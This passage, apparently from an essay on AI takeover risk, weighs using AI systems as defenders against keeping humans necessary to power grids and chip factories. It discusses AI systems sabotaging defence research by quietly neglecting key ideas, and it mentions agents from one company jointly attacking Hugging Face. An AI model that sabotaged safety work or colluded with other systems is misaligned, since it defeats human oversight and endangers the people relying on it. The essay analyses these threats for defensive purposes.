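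The defending AI might also sabotage its own work. Demski noted that in *AI 2027*, AI systems would develop all the defensive technology, and the best of those systems are on the same side. They could fail to invent whatever would stop them. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and comparing them with a list from human experts. A good idea that only the experts listed would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous for employees to agree on, because an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered.

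The agents that attacked Hugging Face together all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would conspire. For now, it would be rash to make AI systems the main defence, but they are still worth using. As long as they stay loyal, they can strengthen people's advantage in force and infrastructure. Using them also puts more weapons and power systems under AI control, so any mistake about their loyalty would do more harm.

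### Keeping people necessary

A government could also deliberately keep AI dependent on people. It might require human crews at power stations, keep robots out of substations and reserve some chip factory work for human technicians.

Keeping people in physical jobs would make AI depend on them only where no machine on the site could do the work and enough people still knew how. New Jersey bans self-service petrol, so attendants fill every car, but drivers could do it themselves. A power worker whose only task is to press a button could also be replaced if a robot could press it. Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained repairers may be scarce once robots have taken over their work, so a country would have to keep people in practice as well as employed.

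In the electricity industry this would be fairly cheap. Roughly 400,000 Americans work in generating and delivering electricity. If each costs an employer $150,000 a year:

- 400,000 × $150,000 = $60 billion a year
- $60 billion ÷ 4.2 trillion kilowatt-hours ≈ 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour

That is about a tenth of the average American electricity price. Complete automation could save at most that much in wages, even if the robots were free.

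Wages matter even less in a chip factory, where 3,000 workers at the same rate cost $450 million a year and the plant may have cost $20 billion to build. Slower growth is the bigger disadvantage. If automation lets a country build factories without waiting for trained staff, one that refuses to automate will fall behind. Suppose two countries start with the same output of chips and drones, and the one that refuses increases it by 20 per cent a year while its rival manages 50 per cent. After five years, the rival makes three times as many. If the drones are of equal quality, that gives it nine times the fighting strength under Lanchester's square law. On Jackson's argument, the gap might be smaller if the rival's automated factories failed often, but few defence ministries would rely on that happening.

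A country that kept its workers would also get little protection in return. An AI needs only one place where it can survive without people, so the advantage humanity gets from AI's dependence is only as strong as it is in the most automated country. To preserve that advantage, all the leading chip-making countries would have to keep their workers, and each would have a reason to cheat. Inspectors could count robots, or send the staff home for a week to see whether the factory stopped, but a government that wanted to hide its progress could stop the machines deliberately.

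Keeping human crews at power stations is more useful to a country acting alone, because it preserves people's control of infrastructure as well as AI's dependence on human workers. The crews could cut off power to a data centre however much other countries had automated, but only if it was on their own grid and nobody with more weapons forced them to keep the power on.
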